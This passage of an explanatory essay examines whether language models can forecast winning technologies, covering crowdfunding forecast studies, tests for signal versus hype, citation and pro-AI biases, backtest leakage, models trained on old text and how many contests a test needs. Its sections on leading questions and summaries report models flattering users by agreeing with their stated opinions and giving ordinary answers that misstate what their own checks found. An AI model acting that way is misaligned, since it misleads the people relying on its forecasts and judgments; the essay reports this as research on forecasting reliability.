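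What counts as a match is also uncertain. In an earlier round of the project, eight people judged whether ideas and papers matched, and they agreed only slightly more than chance. The models may also have seen some of the later papers during training, which would be leakage. However, Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the four and so the most likely to have seen them, did worst, with 53 percent.

This test counts an idea as a hit if even one paper takes it up, so two rival ideas can both be hits. Like the Delphi surveys, it measures whether something will arrive. A version for technology contests would have models predict what share of a topic's papers will use each of several named methods a year later, so that one method could gain only if another lost. Ajith and colleagues' topic forecasts are closer to this, because they concern changes in a topic's share of all papers. But two topics can both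 grow at the expense of a third, and a topic such as image generation can contain several competing methods.

### Which products people will pay for

Forecasts of the market's choice are harder to test, because sales data for a technology take years to arrive. Crowdfunding gives results sooner, because on Kickstarter the public pledges money towards an inventor's product for only a few weeks, after which the total is final. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested forecasts on 30 American technology projects that were still raising money in the autumn of 2025. They published all the forecasts before the results were known, so leakage was impossible.

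Each forecaster read a summary of about 500 words that left out the product's name and the money raised so far. Nineteen models each compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons per model, and predicted which project would raise more. The projects were then ranked by their number of wins. Together, 346 managers with experience of evaluating business options made the same 870 comparisons. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without software.

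Csaszar and colleagues compared the rankings with the money raised, using a rank correlation (1 is a perfect match). The last row of the table gives the score of a rule that requires no judgment, calculated from their funding data. The rule ranks the thirteen physical products above the seventeen apps, websites and software projects, and treats the projects within each group as tied.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
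|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |
| Physical products above software | 0.63 | 69%, guessing within each group |

The rule beats every human forecaster and comes fairly close to the best models. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical products, and the nine that raised the least were all software. Nobody proposed the rule before the results came in, but anyone who knows Kickstarter might have guessed it, so much of the models' lead may come from knowing what its users tend to buy. The summaries left out the website's name, so the managers and investors may not have known that the money would come from Kickstarter.

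Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions seem to reflect more than the rule. The rule correctly orders 87 percent of the pairs that mix a physical product with software, but it doesn't apply when both projects are of the same kind. If Gemini did equally well on the mixed pairs, it must have been right on about 71 percent of the same-kind pairs, which most resemble a choice between competing technologies.

The models' lead over people is less certain than it looks in the table. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), and Gemini was the best of nineteen models. Its lead over the managers is much clearer. The models' scores also varied a lot, and two Claude models that did well on standard benchmarks ranked near the bottom. In a second round, with 26 projects and no human participants, models scored somewhat lower, but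 mostly the same ones did well.

Csaszar and colleagues also measured how much money each forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the true top five raised. The managers' picks captured 85 percent, as much as those of many of the models, while the best investor's captured only 50 percent. The measure depends almost entirely on two products, a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, which together raised more than two thirds of all the money. A forecaster who put both in the top five would score well even after ranking the other 28 poorly. But picking five physical products at random would have captured only about 42 percent, so the better forecasters did recognise something about the two hits.

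Combining forecasts helped much less than it does with bots and professionals on Metaculus. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Averaging Gemini's ranking with GPT-5 Mini's raised it from 0.74 to 0.77, but that gain could easily be chance.

In crowdfunding, as in a technology contest, many separate buyers decide the result, performance is only one of their reasons for choosing, and a few winners take most of the money. On Kickstarter, buyers can see how much a project has already raised. If early pledges attract later ones, a small early lead can grow, as in Arthur's model.

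But the projects weren't competing with each other. A vacuum cleaner and an app for finding basketball games can both succeed, whereas LFP and NMC batteries compete for the same cars. Backers also pledge money for a promised product, so the total pledged doesn't show whether the product works, whether its maker can produce it cheaply, or whether anyone will buy a second one.

The campaigns also ended within weeks, which left incumbents no time to improve. Their outcomes didn't depend on building infrastructure such as a charging network, and no forecast led a government to change its policy. In a ten-year contest, the competing technologies change, so an initial description becomes less useful over time. The models relied mostly on such descriptions, in the form of 500-word summaries.

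## Do language models add information or repeat the hype?

Much of the public text about a new technology comes from people who want it to succeed, such as the companies that sell it and the researchers who need money to develop it. A language model trained on this text might pick up useful facts that few people have time to find, or it might just repeat the most common claims. A single model can do both, providing facts that most people have missed while still rating famous contenders too highly, so the two possibilities need separate tests.

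### Testing for signal

To test for signal, a tester mixes the model's forecast with the crowd forecast and checks whether the mixture is more accurate than the crowd alone. On each question, let *m* be the model's error (the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0) and *c* the crowd's error. A mixture that gives the model a weight of *w* has an error of w·m + (1 − w)·c, so its Brier score is

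w²·M + (1 − w)²·C + 2w(1 − w)·X,

where M and C are the Brier scores of the model and the crowd, and X is the average of m times c. If the weight is small enough, the mixture beats the crowd whenever X is smaller than C. A model that is less accurate than the crowd can therefore still add signal, as long as its errors differ enough from the crowd's.

The AIA Forecaster passed this test because combining its forecasts with the market price gave better forecasts than the price alone. The scores imply an X of about 0.096, which is below the market's C of 0.111. If a model copied the market price, its X would equal C, and mixing in its forecasts would not improve on the price at any weight.

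The tester should choose the weight on one set of questions and score the mixture on another, because some weight will nearly always improve the score on the first set by luck. Few technology contests have a prediction market, so the base rate can stand in for the crowd, but it is usually easier to beat.

### Testing for hype amplification

A model amplifies hype if heavily promoted contenders win less often than it says they will. Here is an invented example. In 20 contests, a model gives the most discussed contender a 70 percent chance, and 9 of the 20 win. The yes-or-no Brier score is

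(9 × 0.3² + 11 × 0.7²) / 20 = 0.31,

which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each of these contenders really had a 70 percent chance, nine or fewer would win only about 2 percent of the time.

Suppose each contest had four contenders. The most discussed one won 45 percent of the time, far more than the 25 percent expected by chance, so publicity was a useful clue. But the model overestimated how much publicity mattered, giving these contenders a 70 percent chance. A forecaster who ignored publicity and gave each of them 25 percent would have scored 0.29, better than the model. Anyone who knew the model's record could correct for this by reading its 70 percent as 45 percent.

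The tester has to pick the most discussed contender using only articles from before the forecast, because winners get more coverage afterwards. The test also needs a comparison group of obscure favourites, because a model might be overconfident about every favourite. Only greater overconfidence about the famous ones would point to hype. A small effect would take many contests to detect, around a hundred if contenders that the model rates at 70 percent win 60 percent of the time.

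None of the studies below runs this test on technology contests. The closest is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions, without letting them search for news. On average their forecasts were 7 to 14 percentage points too high. On the 24 technology questions they were 25 points too high, the largest excess of any topic and more than three times that on geopolitics.

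Human forecasts on Metaculus were also 25 points too high on technology questions before ChatGPT came out. Spiro concludes that the models inherited errors people were already making. If so, the models repeated the public's enthusiasm about technology in full but didn't add to it.

This evidence is weak. With 24 questions, the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, and the human figure is based on only 16 questions. The questions were about whether something would happen, not which of several rivals would win. The three models also leaned towards "yes" on every topic, which would make their results worst on technology if technology questions ended in "no" more often than others.

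### What models remember and favour

Hype could enter a forecast in several ways, most of which researchers have measured outside technology contests. One is the training text, which contains more about a much-discussed technology than an obscure one. The best evidence comes from citations. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and checked the answers against databases. Among the references that existed, the median had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model. Naser concludes that the models over-represent highly cited papers.

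In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. The models chose works 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those in the original sentences, and the gap was widest in sentences that endorsed the earlier work. The models were also less critical, with 11 to 17 percent of their sentences disputing or contrasting with the cited work, compared with 19 percent of the originals. They replaced 12 to 31 percent of the critical sentences with supportive ones. Live web search barely changed the tone of GPT-5.1, one of the six.

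Models that prefer famous papers don't necessarily prefer hyped technologies. When the models in this study did write a critical sentence, they cited work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people did. All ten models Naser tested also invented more references when he asked for recent work than when he asked for foundational work. A model's memory is probably best for the technologies people have written about longest, which may be incumbents or old promises such as the hydrogen car. It could therefore underrate a chemistry announced last year.

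People who use language models don't necessarily pick up the models' bias toward well-cited papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers who adopted the models did not cite well-cited papers more, and drew on more varied work.

Models also seem to overrate AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for the top five investments, fields of study, careers or business ideas. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. Recommending AI could be good advice, so they also ran two experiments with known answers.

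For the first, they took 2,004 American job records, half of them with AI titles, and matched the two halves by occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated the salaries of the AI jobs by 11.0 percent and of the others by 3.5 percent. Changing only a job's title to the AI version raised the estimate by 10.2 percent, but the real AI jobs paid only 2.7 percent more than their matches. The models were right that AI jobs pay more, but they made the difference almost four times too large, much like the model in the invented example.

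In the second experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a university programme awarded in a year. Their overestimates were 28 percent larger for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the difference was 15 percent, which suggests that hard data reduces the bias. Trabelsi and colleagues gave the models no search tools and switched off most of their reasoning, so a forecasting system with search and full reasoning might do better.

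This is the best evidence that models overrate a heavily promoted field, because it compares estimates with known outcomes and includes a control group. The same bias might favour a contender whose maker describes it as AI-powered. The evidence gives little guidance when every contender is a form of AI.

### Overstated summaries

Forecasting systems usually have a model summarise the evidence first, and the summary can overstate the claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, a summary might change "The test cells lasted 1,000 cycles" to "The cells last 1,000 cycles".

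For medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high when a model wrote it as when an expert did. Prompts that asked for accuracy made the problem worse. Models differed a lot, and the Claude models did not generalise significantly more than the original abstracts. All ten models tested date from early 2025 or before.

Newer models still overstate what papers have shown, but they can often catch the mistake. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked six current models whether anyone had already studied them. The models presented 43 earlier papers as near matches, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models were told to check the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34.

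GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98 percent of the questions as unstudied when it had to answer yes or no. But only 8 percent of its ordinary answers stated this plainly, and the rest suggested that earlier work had mostly answered the question. Zyskind then built answers from the model's yes-or-no judgments and paper checks, which raised the 8 percent to 95 percent.

In a technology contest, this error would favour established contenders. A carmaker that asked about a new battery chemistry might read that existing chemistries had nearly solved the problem. Better models may not remove the error. Among the 22 models Zyskind compared, the more capable ones made more accurate judgments, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgments. So a forecaster should ask for a probability instead of relying on the tone of an essay.

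Some overstatement is already in the papers. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections, so a system that reads only abstracts would get the stronger version. Models may also accept claims too readily. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that they rated scientific conclusions higher than both experts and laypeople did.

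### Leading questions

The person asking can introduce hype too. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), six models consistently agreed more with whichever position the wording of a question favoured. The effect was much stronger when they chose the better of two answers than when they judged whether somebody had behaved badly, probably because preferences are more ambiguous. The question of which of two technologies is better also has no settled answer.

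Users' opinions have a similar effect. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that a user's opinion can override what a model knows, whether or not the user claims to be an expert. Opinions stated in the first person have more influence than those attributed to someone else. A manager who writes "I think solid-state batteries will win" before asking for a forecast will probably get a higher estimate for that technology.

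The question "why will solid-state batteries replace lithium-ion?" takes the answer for granted. *FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes this from social pressure, since the model may simply be reasoning from a false premise.

A forecaster can check for both problems by asking the question in two ways, in separate conversations. For example, the probabilities that solid-state batteries will and won't have a majority of the market by 2035 should add up to 100 percent. If they add up to 120 percent, the model is giving too high a probability to whichever outcome the question mentions.

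### News that misleads

Recent news should protect a model against old hype, but it can also introduce new hype. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 prediction-market questions, 25 on each of six topics. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten short extracts from articles published before the question opened. The extracts improved the models' forecasts on finance questions but worsened them on technology questions.

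| Model | Technology, no news | Technology, with news | Finance, no news | Finance, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 52% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 48% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 64% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 68% | 56% | 60% |

Each of these percentages comes from only 25 questions, so a fall of 16 points means four more wrong answers. The examples are more informative than the averages. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June 2025. A model without news correctly answered no, with 85 percent confidence. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it answered yes. Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting. They also found recency bias, in which a few days of excited coverage outweighed the longer record.

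Their third type of error, definition drift, comes from how often a term appears in the news. One question was about when applications would open for MATS, an academic programme. Most of the extracts concerned the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about the show instead. The term "solid-state" could cause the same error in a battery forecast, because news about semi-solid cells already on sale might make a model more confident about solid-state cells, which are still at the prototype stage.

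News may still help forecasters despite these results. Karkar and Chopra ran a single query per question, whereas the AIA Forecaster gained most from search when it chose each new query based on the last. A single search is likely to turn up a promoter's announcement first, and it takes several to find out whether the promoter kept its earlier promises.

### Evidence that models are too cautious

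Some evidence suggests that models don't just repeat hype. In CUSP, the test on scientific advances, most models predicted dates that were too late, and in the Autolab study models underestimated the largest effects. If the models were repeating hype, they should have predicted dates that were too early and overestimated the effects.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of questions. CUSP's date questions covered only advances that had happened, so a forecaster who expects delays looks too pessimistic. Metaculus questions include many events that never happened, which makes forecasters who expected them look too optimistic. The same model could make both mistakes if it gave similar, middling odds to advances that will happen and those that won't.

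Hedging towards 50 percent also lowers forecasts for strong favourites and raises them for long shots. The correction in the AIA Forecaster implies that an unadjusted model gives about 73 percent when 85 would be right, and about 22 percent when 10 would be right. A famous challenger with a true chance of 10 percent would therefore look overhyped at 22, even if its fame had no effect on the model. An obscure long shot would get the same 22 percent, which is another reason for the comparison group.

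A language model that expects every new battery chemistry to arrive late can still be influenced by hype and overestimate the most famous one's chances relative to the others.

### When models make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts one model's forecast can ask several and take the average, but averaging only reduces errors that differ from model to model. If *k* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

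k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent forecasters. Spiro's three models came from three companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By this formula they were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts the figure at 1.3, which is the most that any number of models could be worth at that correlation.

Part of that correlation is unavoidable because a forecast's error is its distance from the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcome. If two people reason well and independently give 30 percent to something that then happens, both are off by 70 points. Questions with known answers give cleaner evidence, because a good enough model could get them all right.

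Models share many errors on those questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models was equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

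A majority vote of language models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model got 90.5 percent of the questions right, while a vote of fifteen models got 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, often because one wrong option was especially attractive. In a technology contest, a heavily promoted technology that goes on to lose would attract models in the same way.

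Agreement between models is more informative when there are many possible wrong answers. When at least three of Naser's models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6 percent of the time, because models that invent a reference rarely invent the same one. A contest with three or four contenders has only two or three wrong answers, so models can easily agree on the same wrong one.

Using models from different developers does little to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a false claim 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will accept it 4 percent of the time. A correlation of ρ between their errors adds 16ρ percentage points. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which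 in this example would cut shared mistakes only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. A slightly less accurate partner would undo most of that gain. In their data, shared mistakes fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

Diversity matters more when models are similarly accurate. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. They used a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro out of the best mixture lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could nearly replace the other. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered it by 1.7 points. Grok 4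 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed more from the rest. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mixture on the same questions they used to score it, so even this modest gain is probably an overestimate.

### When many people ask the same model

Shared errors could also change which technology wins, because buyers who act on a forecast can make it come true. In Arthur's model of two competing technologies, with the numbers from the earlier example, a lead of ten purchases settles the market. If ten buyers followed ten unrelated advisers, each as likely to recommend one technology as the other, the lead would be four or less about nine times in ten. If all ten followed the same language model's recommendation, the lead would be ten, enough to settle the market.

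Finance shows some early signs of this. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study that found orders for shares in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. That would happen if many investors relied on the same few models, though it doesn't prove that they did.

Spiro looked for a similar effect among forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave, but no more than one would expect if people and models were both getting closer to the truth. The study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they may be less likely than a typical buyer to accept a model's answer.

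If crowds come to rely on models, the test of whether models add information will be harder to interpret. Combining a model's forecast with the forecast of a crowd that has already consulted the model could add nothing, even if the crowd's best information came from the model. A fair test would need a crowd that forecasts without models, but the professionals on Metaculus already use them.

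## Could a language model have picked the winners of past contests?

If a model's training data covers how a contest ended, naming the winner doesn't show that the model could have predicted it. Suppose a tester told a current model that the year was 1995, described the lithography methods then in development, and asked which one would print the most advanced chips in 2010. The model would probably name immersion, which the industry's own plan still left out in 2001, but that answer would show only that its training data covers the history of lithography.

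Telling the model to ignore everything after 1995 doesn't help, because it can't keep what it learned about later events from affecting its answers. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* compares this to asking investors what they would have bet before the Brexit vote. They can't reliably say once they know the result, so people judge them on the bets they actually made.

Hiding the names of the contenders doesn't solve the problem either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion weights read about five scientific disputes and had to say which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the other, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted Lorentz's theory. It was right in 87 percent of 60 trials with the real names and 48 percent with the names disguised. Guessing would score 50 percent. Even with the names disguised, the model got relativity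 right every time, because it recognized the formula. A model would also recognize immersion lithography from a description of a lens with a layer of water under it.

The test also shows that disguising a dispute removes useful information, not just the model's memory of the outcome. Two of the five disputes were invented, so the model had presumably never read about them, yet its accuracy on those two fell from 83 to 25 percent when they were disguised. Names carry meaning that a forecaster could fairly use, so a low score on a disguised contest doesn't prove poor judgment.

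### How the outcome leaks into a backtest

A tester could use only contests that ended after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that stated cutoffs can be unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. They acknowledge that the model may have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. Developers can also add recent facts to a chatbot's standing instructions.

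The safest rule is to treat a model's release date as its cutoff. That leaves only a few months of outcomes to test a new model on. An older model allows a longer test but forecasts less well.

Search is another source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One page, dated 14 January, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Website owners often update a page without changing its date.

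A search engine can reveal later events even when every page it returns is old, because it ranks pages by what matters now. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Similarly, a search for lithography articles from 2001 would probably give too high a rank to the few that mentioned immersion.

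The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. The researchers found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, gave away the answer in this way. A tester can avoid this by using only questions where every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

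Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that in advance. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, and even simple programs could answer more than 80 percent of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

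In a question about a past technology contest, the answer is most likely to leak through the list of contenders. A tester who writes a question about the 2001 contest today will include immersion, because it won, and may leave out methods that people have since forgotten. A model could then do well by picking the option that looks out of place for 2001. A fair test would copy the list from a document of the time, which would not include immersion, so the right answer would be "none of these".

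### Replaying the past from a frozen archive

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the leak through search by replacing the live web with a fixed archive of 18.3 million timestamped Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Nine models, all older than the events, forecast 216 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model could read only posts from before a set date, which was at least a day before the market closed and typically about three weeks before.

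Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best, Qwen3-32B, went from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive helped with sports, awards and commodity prices, which Reddit users discuss in detail and which have clear outcomes. It hurt most on entertainment, where nearly all the questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually predicted that, but models with it treated fans' excitement as evidence that a song would. Models made a milder version of the same error on technology and AI questions, which is some direct evidence of hype amplification.

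The archive also did more harm the longer a market had been open. Across eight models, it turned 144 correct answers on long-lived markets into wrong ones and 106 wrong answers into correct ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because chatter accumulates over time. Technology contests attract promotion for years, so the archive may harm forecasts of them too, though few of these markets concerned technology.

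The design also leaks information about the outcome. Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which an automated check, given the outcome, found posts in the archive that strongly supported the side that turned out right. Real forecasters have no guarantee that such evidence exists, so search probably helps less in practice than these results suggest.

This method doesn't work for the lithography contest, because the archive starts in 2024 and any model good enough to be worth testing was trained on text about immersion's win. When FutureSearch makes a forecast, it saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question, but these only help with questions that somebody asked at the time.

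### Models trained only on old text

The more thorough remedy is to train a model that has never seen the outcome. The AI researcher Owain Evans proposed this in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. For example, developers would train a model on text up to 2019 and ask it to forecast events through 2024. Evans was most interested in whether it could predict the course of the pandemic once the first evidence was available. A model with a 1989 cutoff could try to reinvent the web, blockchains or the transformer.

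Evans also described the obstacles. A strong model might need 50 trillion words of text and cost more than $200 million to train. Old text is never entirely free of hindsight, because people decide what to preserve based on what later turned out to matter. Training a single model on text in date order and saving a copy at each cutoff would reduce the cost.

Several groups have since built small models of this kind. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a Polish model with a 1918 cutoff, lists families with a separate model for each year, including TiMaGPT (2011 to 2022) and ChronoGPT (1999 to 2024). The largest model with an early cutoff is talkie, trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). That is about a two-hundredth of what Evans thought a strong model might need.

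In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM and compared it with other models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Guessing scores about 25 percent. The last two rows show ordinary models for comparison.

| Model | Text ends | Weights (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 30% | 22% |
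| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 | 34% | 23% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77% | 52% |

The best of the dated models is only slightly ahead of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many weights. Part of the gap between dated and modern models comes from the modern wording of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate common-sense test in the style of about 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent but remained well ahead.

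Poor source material also holds these models back, because software makes many mistakes when it transcribes scans of old books. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70 percent. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

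Text from after a model's cutoff date still leaks into its training data. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned some details of the Second World War. TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that leak to library records that date a journal by its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can be dated before 1913. Turning a model with a cutoff date into a chatbot can add leakage, because developers often use a modern model to write or grade the training examples. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only answers whose words came from the old source text, apart from common words such as "the".

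Developers have mostly tested these models on general ability and on whether they know about events after their cutoffs. *DatedGPT* (2026), for example, reports scores on standard benchmarks. The nearest thing to a forecasting test is a measure of surprise, which is how improbable a text is according to the model. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 one-line descriptions of historical events. It was higher for events after 1930, rising most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelling off. That suggests the cutoff worked, but it doesn't show how well talkie would forecast. When someone asked talkie about 2026, it described a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

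Some of these models have cutoffs that suit past contests. GPT-1900 could forecast the car contest, the 2001 version of ChronoGPT could forecast lithography, and the 2011 version of TiMaGPT could forecast the 2012 ImageNet competition. But TiMaGPT is the size of the smallest GPT-2 and only continues text, so even getting a usable probability from it would be hard.

In such a test, success would be stronger evidence than failure. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its dated models as a conservative lower bound. If a weak model with no leaked knowledge of the outcome forecasts well, the outcome must have been partly predictable from what people had written by then. If it forecasts badly, a stronger model might still have done better.

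### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis calls this the Einstein Test and regards it as a test for artificial general intelligence, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

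This tests invention rather than forecasting, but it bears on technology contests where the eventual winner isn't yet on anyone's list, as with immersion in 2001. One clean success would also be enough evidence, because a model would not derive the equations of general relativity by luck, whereas a guess between two contenders is right half the time.

The test would have to be free of later knowledge, though. The journal error that Luo and colleagues found is especially serious here, because later volumes of a physics journal founded before 1911 could bring relativity into the training data. The person running the test could also reveal the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving the system observations from before relativity and some consistency constraints, but someone who knows the theory has to choose them and might choose exactly the ones that lead to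 it.

A project called Machina Mirabilis recently tried this test. A failure by today's models trained only on text from before a cutoff date would prove little, since GPT-1900, from the same developer, did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions.

### How many contests a test needs

Even with a strong model and a perfectly clean cutoff, there would be too few contests for a good test. Suppose a forecaster picks the winner between two contenders 60 percent of the time, and a tester wants to tell this forecaster from someone who is guessing. A guesser should have only a 5 percent chance of scoring far enough above or below half to seem better or worse than luck, and the real forecaster should have an 80 percent chance of passing.

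Over *n* contests, a guesser's share of correct picks averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). Guessers land more than 1.96 standard deviations from their average 5 percent of the time, so the pass mark is 0.5 + 1.96 × √(0.25/n). The forecaster's share averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). To pass 80 percent of the time, the forecaster's average has to be 0.84 standard deviations above the pass mark. Setting the two expressions for the pass mark equal and solving for *n* gives

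n = [ (1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √0.24) / (0.6 − 0.5) ]² ≈ 194.

The forecaster would need to name at least 111 of the 194 winners. The number needed falls quickly as accuracy rises.

| Share of winners the forecaster picks | Contests needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Records from the time probably identify the contenders and the favourite for dozens of past contests at most. With 20 contests, a forecaster has to get 15 right to pass the test. One who is right 60 percent of the time would do so only about one time in eight, so the test would usually miss real skill at that level.

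Guessing is also too easy a standard. If the early favourite wins 70 percent of contests, a useful forecaster has to be right more than 70 percent of the time. It takes about 640 contests to distinguish a forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time from a rule of always picking the favourite, even if the favourite's win rate is known exactly.

Probabilities help because they show which picks the forecaster was sure of. If a forecaster has no idea about half the contests and says so, but picks the winner in 70 percent of the others, overall accuracy is 60 percent. A test of picks alone then needs 194 contests to distinguish the forecaster from chance. Deciding in advance to count only the confident forecasts reduces that to 47 confident forecasts, or about 94 contests in all.

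### A test that could start now

A forward test avoids most of the leaks, because nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts. Live benchmarks already test forecasts of elections and prices this way. For technology, the test needs many small contests that end within a year or two. Many such contests exist. Carmakers in each country choose between LFP and NMC batteries, heat-pump makers choose between refrigerants, and programmers choose between software libraries that do the same job.

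A tester should pick contests by a fixed rule instead of choosing the interesting ones. For example, the tester might include every pair of rival products in a sales database where the smaller has at least a quarter of the pair's combined sales, which excludes contests that are already over. For each pair, the tester would ask which product will have the larger share on a set date, according to a named source. That question always has an answer, even if a third product overtakes both, and the tester can ask separately whether one will.

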